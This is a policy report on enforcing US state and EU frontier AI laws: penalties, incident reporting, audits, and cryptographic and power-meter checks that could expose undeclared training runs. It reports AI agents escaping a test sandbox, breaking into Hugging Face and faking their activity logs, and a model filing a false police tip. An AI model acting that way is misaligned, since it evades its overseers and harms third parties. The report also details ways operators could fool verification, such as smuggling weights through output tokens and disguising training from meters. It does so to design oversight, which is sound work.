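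SB 53 doesn't require anyone to declare a training run. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model when it makes it available to others. If a large developer keeps the model for its own use, it must still send the state summaries of any assessments of the catastrophic risk from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it proposes. A company that trained a model in secret would probably omit it from these summaries and might well breach its own framework, but the state has no list of training runs to check the summaries against.

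Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so a developer might argue that the rule doesn't apply to a model it never offers to anyone.

SB 53's penalty clause also covers only large developers. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has little revenue must report serious incidents, yet the clause sets no fine for failing to do so.

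### Waiting for the developer to report

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

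The state official responsible for receiving incident reports told a hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The law counts four kinds of critical safety incident. Two, theft of a model's parameters and loss of control, count only if someone dies or is injured. Another requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The break-in did not cause harm on that scale.

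The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI's test was about hacking. According to Mission Local, the agents had also faked parts of their activity logs. However, deception counts only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. An unscrupulous developer could decide most doubtful cases in its own favour without anyone else hearing of them.

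In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models still in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI had already faced the consequences of disclosure, so it had an obvious interest in putting its rivals under the same duty. On 7 December, state lawmakers introduced bills that would place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans (KTVU, 2026, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*), but these aren't law.

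Even when an incident clearly qualifies, the reporting deadline depends on what the developer knows. California allows 15 days from discovery. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois's 72-hour period starts once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. A company therefore can't gain time by putting off a formal conclusion. Both states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

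A case from Philadelphia shows how much time can pass before discovery. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic reported it publicly in October, along with other unintended actions by its models. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Nothing suggests that the tip or the delay breached any of these four laws. But if a company took 60 days to discover a reportable incident, it would have to report by day 75 under California's deadline and by day 63 under a 72-hour deadline. Most of the delay would come before discovery in both cases, and only better monitoring inside the company could remove it.

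### Employees and auditors

Employees may know about a violation long before the state does. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain managers. If a dismissed whistleblower shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

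However, the term covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the chips could notice a hidden training run and still not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility. "Illusion" is a little strong, since SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for other employees who report violations. DLA Piper (2026) compares the three states and finds that Illinois adopted California's protections and that the RAISE Act has none of its own.

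SB 53 also does not offer informants a reward, such as the share of penalties that Grunewald suggested for people who report chip smuggling. A reward might not persuade many people anyway, because the fines are so low. A fifth of the maximum fine would be $200,000, a poor return for risking a career at a frontier AI company.

New York relies more on a permanent supervisor. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will register developers, issue regulations and charge fees to pay for its work. The office may become good at noticing missing paperwork, but it will have more trouble detecting incidents that registered developers don't disclose.

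Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law's framework requirements. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it and send a copy to the state. These audits should make it much harder for developers to neglect the framework altogether.

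How much else an audit reveals will depend on what the auditor may examine. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let in researchers from METR and Redwood Research. Mission Local reports that they agreed to study only an 18-day period and not to judge how well the company's safeguards had worked, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. An auditor with a legal mandate may be able to refuse such terms. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the Super Micro defendants allegedly found a "friendly" one. According to DLA Piper, one proposal would have the federal government license and oversee auditing organisations, which would help reduce the developer's influence. Even a strict auditor can't find a training run that is missing from every record it sees, unless technical checks on the chips reveal it.

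SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered by the law.

### The caps compared with revenue and training costs

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. A year later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said some models then in training cost about $1 billion. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion. These figures are rough and rather old, but they are adequate here because the fines being compared differ by a factor of a thousand.

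California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers to adopt a safety protocol and be able to shut a model down. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum fine would have been 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later violations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A stronger version of this penalty would cap fines at the full cost of the company's largest training run.

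| Maximum fine for a company with $13 billion in revenue and a $1 billion training run | Amount | Share of the run's cost | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California; New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.1% | 40 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million | 0.3% | 2 hours |
| SB 1047, first violation | $100 million | 10% | 3 days |
| SB 1047, later violations | $300 million | 30% | 8 days |
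| EU | $390 million | 39% | 11 days |
| Full cost of the largest run | $1 billion | 100% | 4 weeks |

If a $1 million fine were the only consequence, it could still fail to deter a violation worth $2 million even if the state caught every violator (p = 1). The company in the table has revenue of about $36 million a day. If reporting an incident would delay a product that brings in a tenth of that revenue, keeping quiet would be worth more than the maximum fine once the delay reached seven hours.

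The limits apply to each violation, so fines can add up. A developer that concealed 80 reportable incidents would risk $80 million in California and, if each counted as a separate violation, $238 million in New York. But a single very serious violation carries a fine of no more than $1 million in either state. New York also charges $1,000 a day for failing to file certain disclosures, according to AI Law Wiki. This fine grows with the offence, as the fine per ton did in the Acid Rain Program, but it comes to only $365,000 a year.

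The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's revenue. For Alphabet, Google's parent, 3 per cent of 2024 revenue would be more than $10 billion. But turnover is an imperfect guide to how much a company gains from a violation. A new developer that spent $1 billion on training before selling anything would face a maximum of €15 million, while a huge retailer with a minor AI model would face a maximum in the billions.

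Training cost is probably a better guide, at least for an undeclared run. A company spends $1 billion on a run only if it expects to get more than that back, so companies usually expect larger gains from larger runs. Basing the cap on the developer's largest run, instead of the one involved in the violation, also prevents a rich developer from getting a low cap by breaking the rules with a small model. Because the cap is a maximum, a court could still impose a much smaller fine for a late report.

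The gain from a hidden run could still exceed the fine. Suppose the run would bring the developer $200 million after all its costs. SB 1047's first-violation cap of $100 million couldn't deter it even if punishment were certain, whereas a $1 billion fine would need a 20 per cent chance of being imposed. If the gain were $2 billion, even a certain $1 billion fine would be too small. Training methods also improve, so a developer may later get an equally valuable model from a cheaper run, which would lower the cap without reducing the gain.

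Someone also has to work out what the training run cost. SB 1047 would have used average market prices for cloud computing, a sensible way to avoid arguments over a company's accounts. This method still requires an estimate of how much computing the run used, and the developer has the best records of an undeclared run.

### Enforcement so far

The first major state lawsuits against AI developers rely on laws other than the frontier AI laws. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment despite knowing they were dangerous, and that it misled the public about its safeguards.

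According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. Although $2,500 is far less than SB 53's $1 million, courts can count very large numbers of violations under the Unfair Competition Law. In 2022, a California appeals court approved $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation under this law and a related one on advertising. If a court counted misleading statements to OpenAI's users in a similar way, the total could far exceed anything available under SB 53.

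The lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The law may not have required it to disclose the rest, so these figures don't show how often developers break the rules. But if the allegation is true, it suggests that voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for detection.

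Even a formal investigation may not obtain the rest quickly. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September, and the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes this. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and had engaged constructively with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The case is pending, and the complaint's claims remain allegations.

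Boone reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. Florida's lawsuit, filed on 1 June, also names Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Suing an executive may partly answer the objection that shareholders pay a company's fines while managers keep the benefits.

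Under each of the new American laws, only the state's attorney general can seek fines, and Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits. If the attorney general's office is busy, or reluctant to fight an important local employer, the chance of punishment falls even if many violations come to light. At the hearing in August, the chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

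### Does reputation do the work of a fine?

Defenders of low fines can reply that developers have much more than $1 million to lose. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns of lost goodwill among people who use AI, as well as official penalties. Business customers might cancel contracts with a developer that hid a dangerous incident, and injured people might sue. Sigman suspected that European factories obeyed the carbon market's rules for similar reasons, since the fines alone didn't seem large enough to make them comply.

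OpenAI's experience partly supports this. The Hugging Face attack led to no fine under SB 53, but it did lead to a state lawsuit, demands from members of Congress, and a call for transparency from a coalition of attorneys general. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes that call. OpenAI published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards, and a $1 million fine would have added little to the pressure it faced.

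An incident harms a developer's reputation only if it becomes public, and the developer often controls whether it does. Suppose an incident would cost a developer $200 million in lost business if it became public, and there is a 30 per cent chance that outsiders would discover it without a report. Reporting it publicly costs $200 million, while hiding it costs, on average, 30 per cent of $201 million (the lost business plus a $1 million fine), or about $60 million. A developer that considers only money will hide it, and the more business it would lose from disclosure, the more it saves by hiding the incident.

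Bentham's problem arises again here, where the gain from concealment is the loss of reputation a company avoids. If the chance of discovery is 30 per cent, the extra penalty for concealment would have to exceed $467 million for reporting to cost less than concealing. Some of that penalty could come from customers, who may punish a cover-up much more harshly than an accident. If the only extra penalty is a $1 million fine, the chance of discovery has to be above 99.5 per cent.

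California reduces the conflict by keeping incident reports confidential. They are exempt from the state's public records law, and the annual summaries that begin in 2027 will contain only anonymised totals. A developer can therefore report an incident to the state without telling its customers, so it has less reason to hide one. But customers can't punish a developer for an incident they never hear about, so the state can't count on them to make up for its low fines. Illinois favours more public disclosure and requires developers to publish their audit reports, though with redactions.

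Customers also need a safer developer to switch to. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon after OpenAI did, and OpenAI's spokesperson complained that California had singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. If that is true, a customer who leaves OpenAI over safety may only be switching to a developer that has the same problem or has said less about it.

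## Cryptographic checks for undeclared training in declared data centres

The new frontier AI laws rely mostly on developers to report what they have trained. Ansari finds that neither the European Union, the United States nor Britain has an independent technical way to check whether a developer has reported its computing accurately or disclosed every training run. Inspectors could find out by reading everything on the developer's computers, but those computers hold valuable models, source code and customers' data. Researchers have designed checks that would expose false records without revealing what accurate records contain. The checks work in declared data centres, whose chips inspectors know about and can examine.

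Most of the designs follow the same procedure. A device records evidence of the work the chips do. The operator keeps this record and gives the verifier a cryptographic commitment, which is a short code that ties the operator to the record without revealing it. The code is usually a hash, calculated from the record with a public formula. Changing one character of the record changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different record with the same hash.

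Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching records in a secure facility. Computers there check that the records fit the hashes, rerun some of the work to see whether it gives the stated result, and report only whether each record passed. An operator that has disguised a training run as customer service can't change the record without failing the hash check, and rerunning the supposed customer service should give a different result from the one the device captured.

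### Shavit's proposal

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out an early version of this procedure for training. During training, chips repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up most of an AI model. In Shavit's design, built-in software on each chip interrupts training at random moments, about once every ten days, and stores a hash of the weights in the chip's memory. The operator keeps a training transcript that includes the data in order, the settings and a series of saved copies of the model.

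Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips, either on the operator's premises or at a neutral site. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. The operator has to show which training run produced each one. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier reruns only a few short stretches between saved copies. If the operator's records say that k steps of training turned the weights Wᵢ into Wᵢ₊ₖ, and the rerun produces W′ᵢ₊ₖ, the stretch passes when

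‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < δ.

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, and δ is a small tolerance. The verifier needs the tolerance because tiny hardware variations make even two honest runs diverge.

Inspectors need to check fewer chips to detect a larger training run. Suppose an operator owns 100,000 chips and uses some of them for a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly above California's threshold for a frontier model. Shavit calculates that inspecting 60 chips a year would give a 90 per cent chance of finding one used in the run. For a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, inspectors would need to check about 24,300. Shavit also estimates that about 230 inspectors could monitor 10 million chips worldwide for runs of 10²⁵ operations, compared with the 280 inspectors that the International Atomic Energy Agency had for nuclear sites in 2021.

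Shavit left open the hardest problem, how to tell a genuine transcript from a forgery that leads to the same weights. Researchers had already fooled earlier tests of this kind. Shavit's suggestions include making the operator commit to its data and settings before training begins, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will record, and having the verifier keep some of its tests secret. The design also needs a reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until someone finds one, the operator would have to exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

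### How many records to check

The same arithmetic applies to any kind of record. Suppose a share s of the records is false and the verifier picks n of them independently at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − s of being true, so the chance that all n are true is (1 − s)ⁿ. The chance of picking at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If 5 per cent of the records are false and the verifier picks 100, this comes to 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent.

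| Share of records that are false (s) | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 63% | 99.996% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The number of random checks needed to find a hidden run depends on the run's share of the records, not on the total number of records. A data centre with 100,000 chips that made one record per chip per hour would produce 876 million records a year. A hidden run that used 2,000 of the chips for three months would account for 0.5 per cent of them, and 600 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of its records. With 1,200 checks, the chance of missing them all falls from 5 per cent to about 0.25 per cent. Once the recording system is in place, this part of achieving certainty costs little, although Becker assumed that certainty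 is expensive.

The formula assumes that the records cover all the work the chips do, that the samples are unpredictable, and that the verifier chooses them after the operator has committed to its records. The operator will attack whichever assumption is weakest. If the hidden run uses a cable that bypasses the recording device, all the records will be true and no amount of sampling will find the run. To prevent either side from steering the choice of samples, each can commit to a secret number, then both can reveal and combine their numbers.

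Finally, the check must recognise false records. Random mistakes do little damage. If the check misses half of the false records at random, 100 samples still catch the operator 92 per cent of the time in the 5 per cent example. But an operator that learns how to forge one record can probably forge them all in the same way. If there is a 20 per cent chance that it has such a method, or an unmonitored cable, the chance of detection can't exceed 80 per cent, even if the verifier checks every record. The 99.4 per cent figure is therefore only the chance that the sample includes a false record. The certainty of detection will depend mostly on how hard it is to evade the recording devices and fool the tests.

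### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues respond to this uncertainty by proposing six largely independent layers of checks.

| Layer | How it could expose undeclared training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign records of the code and data they run | Attackers have often broken such features |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
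| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Sensors estimate the total work done, and reruns check how much of it the declarations explain | Estimates are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions in what staff say | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | States spy on one another | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

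If three layers each had a 60 per cent chance of exposing a hidden run, and their failures were unrelated, at least one would expose it 94 per cent of the time. In practice some failures would be related. For instance, a small, loyal team could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. Baker and colleagues also point out that a violator will look for the place where it is least likely to be caught, which may be a hidden data centre.

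The human layers need the least new technology. OpenAI credited 287 people for work on GPT-4 and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for its Gemini models, so a violator may have to keep many people quiet. Baker and colleagues warn that the number of people involved could fall as AI takes over more of the research.

The chips' own security features are hard to trust, though they give the clearest view of what the chips do. Intel reported 55 weaknesses discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features. Replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices avoid much of this expense because the operator can add them to existing chips.

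Reruns can miss what researchers call a gluing attack, in which the operator joins pieces of different training runs and presents them as one. Every stretch is genuine except at the joins. If only one stretch in 10,000 contains a join, rerunning 100 stretches at random has a 1 per cent chance of hitting it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend checking every stretch with tests that take little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

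An operator could submit a "training" program that only copies in finished weights hidden among its data. Rerunning the program would reproduce the claimed result exactly, so the verifier would have to examine the code as well. Baker and colleagues don't yet know which combination of tests would rule out every forgery.

### Recording what leaves the data centre

Designs published in 2026 concentrate on the data that enters and leaves a group of chips. This makes sense if the United States and China, for example, distrust each other's chips and don't want to wait years for new ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that hashes all the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Only the hashes go to the verifier. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without processing it, gives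 the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives. The operator can then confirm that none of its secrets are leaking, and neither side has to trust the other's electronics.

The device makes the finished model hard to take out of the building, although it can't directly detect training inside. The operator could still use the hidden model on site to answer customers, but those answers should fail to match a rerun of the declared model.

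An operator might try to smuggle the model out in small pieces within ordinary traffic. It could hide data in unused parts of the messages or in their timing, so the device overwrites those parts and sends the messages on a fixed schedule. The AI's answers to customers are a bigger problem. Because reruns don't reproduce them exactly, an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word). If a data centre's 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that adds up to 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

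Making the computations exactly repeatable would close most of this gap. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software for this, supposedly with little loss of speed. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* takes a related approach, measuring how well a permitted computation predicts each token, because better predictions leave less room for hidden data.

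*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) is a working paper on a complete system for rival states. A detailed draft, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, proposes putting simple recording devices on the cables and doing the complicated analysis in a secure facility on the operator's premises. Each side brings its own computers to the facility and runs the same check, so a rigged machine would produce a visible disagreement. The machine that reruns the work receives the inputs but not the operator's claimed result, so it can't simply repeat the expected answer.

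The verifier can also recheck old records as its software improves. A forged record therefore has to pass every test the verifier might develop while the agreement requires the operator to keep it. This makes eventual detection more likely, although a sanction imposed years later may deter less.

Training is harder to monitor this way than serving customers. A few hundred chips can serve customers as a closed group, and the recorder needs to capture only the traffic in and out of that group. A training run may need a closed group as large as the whole data centre, or recorders on the internal links, which carry far more data. Baker and colleagues estimate that a single tap on such links could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to record only samples of the traffic. Guards, cameras and shielding would also have to stop the operator from getting data out by radio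 or through the power lines.

### What works today

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judged that checks on data centres could be possible within a few years, given a serious effort. Engineers have built some of the parts but not a complete system. Stock exchanges already use network taps to monitor trades, and researchers have built devices that remove hidden data from messages at 100 billion bits a second. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried out confidential safety tests with Anthropic, using security features in existing chips. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated part of their device in software at 39 million bits a second, but the hardware still needs to be built and tested against attacks. They expect a demonstration to take a small team a few months.

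Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the secure facility. These proofs show a verifier that a computation gave a stated result without revealing the private data used. For a model with 13 billion weights, one chip takes about 13 minutes to prove a single answer, so it is more practical to prove only a sample of answers. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* considers a company with 200,000 chips that uses 100 of them to produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof succeeds, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of that day's answers broke the rules.

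These figures are for using a model, not training one. Existing proof systems can handle the use and light retraining of fairly small models, and Ansari puts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature ways of governing AI hardware. Even a perfect proof that one training run followed the rules wouldn't rule out other runs. To do that, the verifier would still need a complete record of what the chips did.

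### Opponents who don't want to be caught

No combination of these checks will make cheating impossible, but deterrence doesn't require that. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Aumann and Lindell studied how several parties can calculate something from their combined data without showing the data to one another. Earlier methods either worked only if everyone followed the instructions or defended against people who would try anything, which took a lot of computation. Aumann and Lindell proposed a middle case, the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but only if they won't get caught. They thought this described many businesses and governments.

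The deterrence factor, ε, measures protection as the minimum chance that the other parties detect an attempt to cheat. In the basic method, one party prepares two scrambled copies of the calculation. The other party opens one at random to check it, and both parties then use the unopened copy. A cheater who tampers with one copy has an even chance of exposure, so ε is 1/2. If the first party prepares ten copies and the other opens nine, ε rises to 9/10.

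The deterrence factor, ε, is cryptography's counterpart to Becker's p, but it covers only the chance that cheating is detected. If detected cheating is punished with probability q, then p = ε × q. Both ε and p are probabilities per attempt, so a party that cheats in 1% of sessions can be caught in no more than 1% of sessions, however good the protocol is.

Shavit had already assumed that operators would behave like covert adversaries, which favours the verifier because an operator that wants to stay hidden has to avoid detection every time. If each week of a hidden run carried an independent 20 per cent chance of exposure, the chance of exposure within ten weeks would be 89 per cent. But the weeks may not be independent. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* notes that an operator could practise on a replica of the monitoring system and attack the real one only with methods that work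 reliably.

Covert security also allows a cheater to succeed and then be caught. In Aumann and Lindell's setting, the cheater may learn the other party's secrets. Likewise, a developer may already have used or copied its hidden model by the time a random check exposes the training run. A government that expected the model to give it a decisive military advantage might accept the risk of being caught.

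### Proof that outsiders can check

In the original version of covert security, the victim knows that the other party cheated but can't prove it, since the victim could have forged the messages. A small company that catches a powerful one cheating might therefore not be believed. *Calling out Cheaters* (Asharov and Orlandi, 2012) added public verifiability. An honest party that detects cheating gets a certificate that identifies the cheater and that anyone can check. The certificate doesn't reveal the honest party's private data, and nobody can produce a valid one against an innocent party.

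Each participant registers a digital key in advance and uses it to sign messages. Signatures alone aren't enough, because a cheater who learned that the other party was about to check the corrupted copy could break off contact, leaving the victim with a suspicion but no certificate. Asharov and Orlandi solve this with oblivious transfer. The sender supplies signed answers to every possible check, and the receiver gets only the answer it chose, without the sender learning which one that was. The cheater must therefore decide whether to risk being caught without knowing what the other party will check.

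They also calculate how high the deterrence factor has to be. If a party gets U_h from honesty, U_c from successful cheating and U_f from being caught, it does better to be honest when

ε > (U_c − U_h) / (U_c − U_f).

The top of the fraction is the gain from cheating, g, and the bottom is everything the cheater loses if detected, f, including that gain. If punishment always follows detection, this is Becker's condition, p × f > g.

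Suppose honesty is worth $10 million to a company and successful cheating $14 million. If only its partner finds out, the company ends up with $6 million, so the probability of detection, ε, must exceed 50 per cent to make cheating worth less than honesty on average. If everyone finds out and the company ends up $26 million in debt, ε need only exceed 10 per cent. Public proof thus makes punishment more severe without higher fines. It also lets customers, suppliers and foreign governments act on the evidence without trusting the party that found it.

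Kolesnikov and Malozemoff (2015), in *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free*, argue that the lack of such proof had kept covert security out of many practical uses, and they work on reducing the overhead of providing it.

### Deposits that a cheater forfeits

Cryptographers have also proposed attaching a financial penalty to the certificate. Each participant pays a deposit into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds funds and releases them by fixed rules. If somebody submits a valid certificate, the cheater loses the deposit. Otherwise, everyone gets their money back. The penalty follows detection almost automatically, so q is close to 1 and there is little delay.

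If a cheater keeps its gain g even when caught, then by Bentham's rule the deposit has to exceed g/ε, which is twice the gain when ε is 1/2. A deposit could also deter a shell company like Hsu's.

Honest participants bear a cost too, because they can't use the money while the contract holds it. At 5 per cent interest, a $1 billion deposit costs its owner $50 million a year. The contract would also have to hold the deposit for as long as the verifier might test old records. Otherwise, a developer could collect its money before a better test exposed the forgery.

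### From protocols to data centres

To prove a hidden training run publicly, the operator and the verifier's recording device would both have to sign each hash when the device made it, so that neither side could later invent or disown the evidence. Signatures alone would not be enough, because the hash would also have to correspond to what the chips did. *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (2021) addresses a similar problem, in which one party commits to a number and the other wants assurance that this number went into their joint calculation. That calculation takes place inside the protocol, whereas in a data centre only seals, cameras and inspections connect the hash to the physical machines.

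The operator could also withhold a requested record and blame a broken disk. Unlike the cheater in Asharov and Orlandi's protocol, it learns which record the verifier wants before it has to produce it. Shavit would treat refusal as a sign of guilt. A milder rule would allow a fixed number of missing records and count any beyond that number as violations, much as the EPA assumes high emissions when a monitor fails. If the verifier published each request with a deadline, anyone could see that the operator had missed it.

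Secrecy is a harder problem, because Asharov and Orlandi's certificate protects the victim's data, whereas the confidential evidence in a data centre belongs to the accused. The secure facility could announce that a record had failed and publish its hash, but outsiders couldn't tell from the hash whether the record broke a rule, so they would have to trust the facility. If zero-knowledge proofs of training become practical, the regime could instead require the operator to publish a proof for every record the verifier selects. Everyone could then see whether a proof was missing or invalid.

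A check can fail even when nobody has cheated, because cosmic rays can flip a bit in a computer's memory and the verifier's software may contain mistakes. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that operators could pass off cheating as malfunction, but treating every malfunction as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. It recommends testing the system for common false alarms and agreeing in advance on how to investigate them. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the chips or a partial penalty. Automatic loss of a deposit might therefore suit missed deadlines, while a rerun that gives the wrong result would need a human investigation before anyone lost money.

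## Power meters and hidden facilities: how certain detection is

Cryptographic checks can miss a training run if the recording devices don't capture everything the chips do. A power meter is a separate check, because chips can't train a model without electricity. The verifier can clamp the meter to the supply cable and doesn't have to trust the chips or the operator's staff.

When thousands of chips train a model together, they all compute for a moment and then exchange their results. Each cycle takes about a second, and power consumption drops by about 30 per cent during the exchange, so a meter records a regular rhythm. Serving a model to customers also uses a lot of power, but without that rhythm. In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues estimated how reliably a verifier could distinguish training from serving.

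The frequency of training cycles drifts because each cycle cannot end until the slowest chip finishes. A simple test for a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of runs with a perfectly steady frequency, but only 23 per cent of runs with moderate drift. Kimpson and colleagues therefore adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a faint signal as its frequency changes.

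They had no recordings from real data centres, whose operators keep such measurements private, so they simulated power consumption from published descriptions. In each simulated facility, one large job took up 90 per cent of the AI workload's peak power. They set the alarm to go off in 1 per cent of five-minute recordings when the large job was serving customers. When the job was training and the operator didn't try to hide it, the method detected it in at least 96 per cent of recordings. Two meter readings a second were enough, but at one reading a second detection fell to 33 per cent.

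A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per five-minute period is too high for continuous monitoring, because a day contains 288 such periods and a compliant data centre would set off almost three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues instead combine the evidence from successive periods and limit the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent per run. Three of 2,000 simulated compliant facilities set off an alarm within a day. In theory the rate stays below 0.1 per cent however long the verifier watches, provided that false alarms in different periods are unrelated. That may not hold in a real facility, where the same harmless machine might cause a false alarm every night.

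### What it costs to hide from the meter

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways of disguising training. Seven each hid at most 24 per cent of the five-minute recordings, but the strongest form of the eighth hid 73 per cent. With longer monitoring, the verifier caught 44 per cent of the runs that used this form within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and at least 87 per cent within a day.

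Watching for longer would hardly improve detection. Of the 200 such runs in the simulation, 26 went undetected on the first day. The test would probably never catch 25 of those, because the evidence doesn't build up over time.

The disguise makes training less efficient. The version that escaped detection most often needed 93 per cent more computing to produce an equally good model, or 81 per cent more after careful tuning. Another version needed 267 per cent more, and the verifier caught every run that used it within six hours. These figures come from training a model with only 30 million weights and may differ at the frontier. Gargiulo and Kulp, whom Kimpson and colleagues cite, measured four other disguises on a real chip and found that they reduced its useful output by 28 to 69 per cent.

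The extra cost of disguising a run deters violations even when the meter misses them, because it reduces the gain, g. Suppose a run costs $100 million and produces a model worth $180 million. An undisguised run would make a profit of $80 million before any penalty. If the disguise adds 93 per cent to the cost, the developer loses $13 million even if nobody catches it.

For a more valuable model, the developer has to decide whether the disguise is worth paying for. Let C be the cost of the run, h the extra share that the disguise adds, and p₁ and p₂ the chances of punishment without and with it. The disguise pays only if

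(p₁ − p₂) × f > h × C.

If punishment is certain without the disguise and 87 per cent likely with it, the disguise is worthwhile only if the penalty, f, is more than seven times the cost of the run. Hiding therefore becomes more attractive as penalties rise and less attractive as it gets more expensive. A government that wants a military advantage might pay double anyway, but it would then need twice as many chips or twice as much time, and either would give others more chances to discover the run.

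An alarm also doesn't prove a violation, because the meter detects a regular rhythm that other kinds of computing can produce. If the rules allow small training runs, those would set off alarms too, and the method can't tell how large a run is. Inspectors would have to follow up each alarm by examining the operator's records or rerunning some of the work. There may also be better disguises that nobody has tested.

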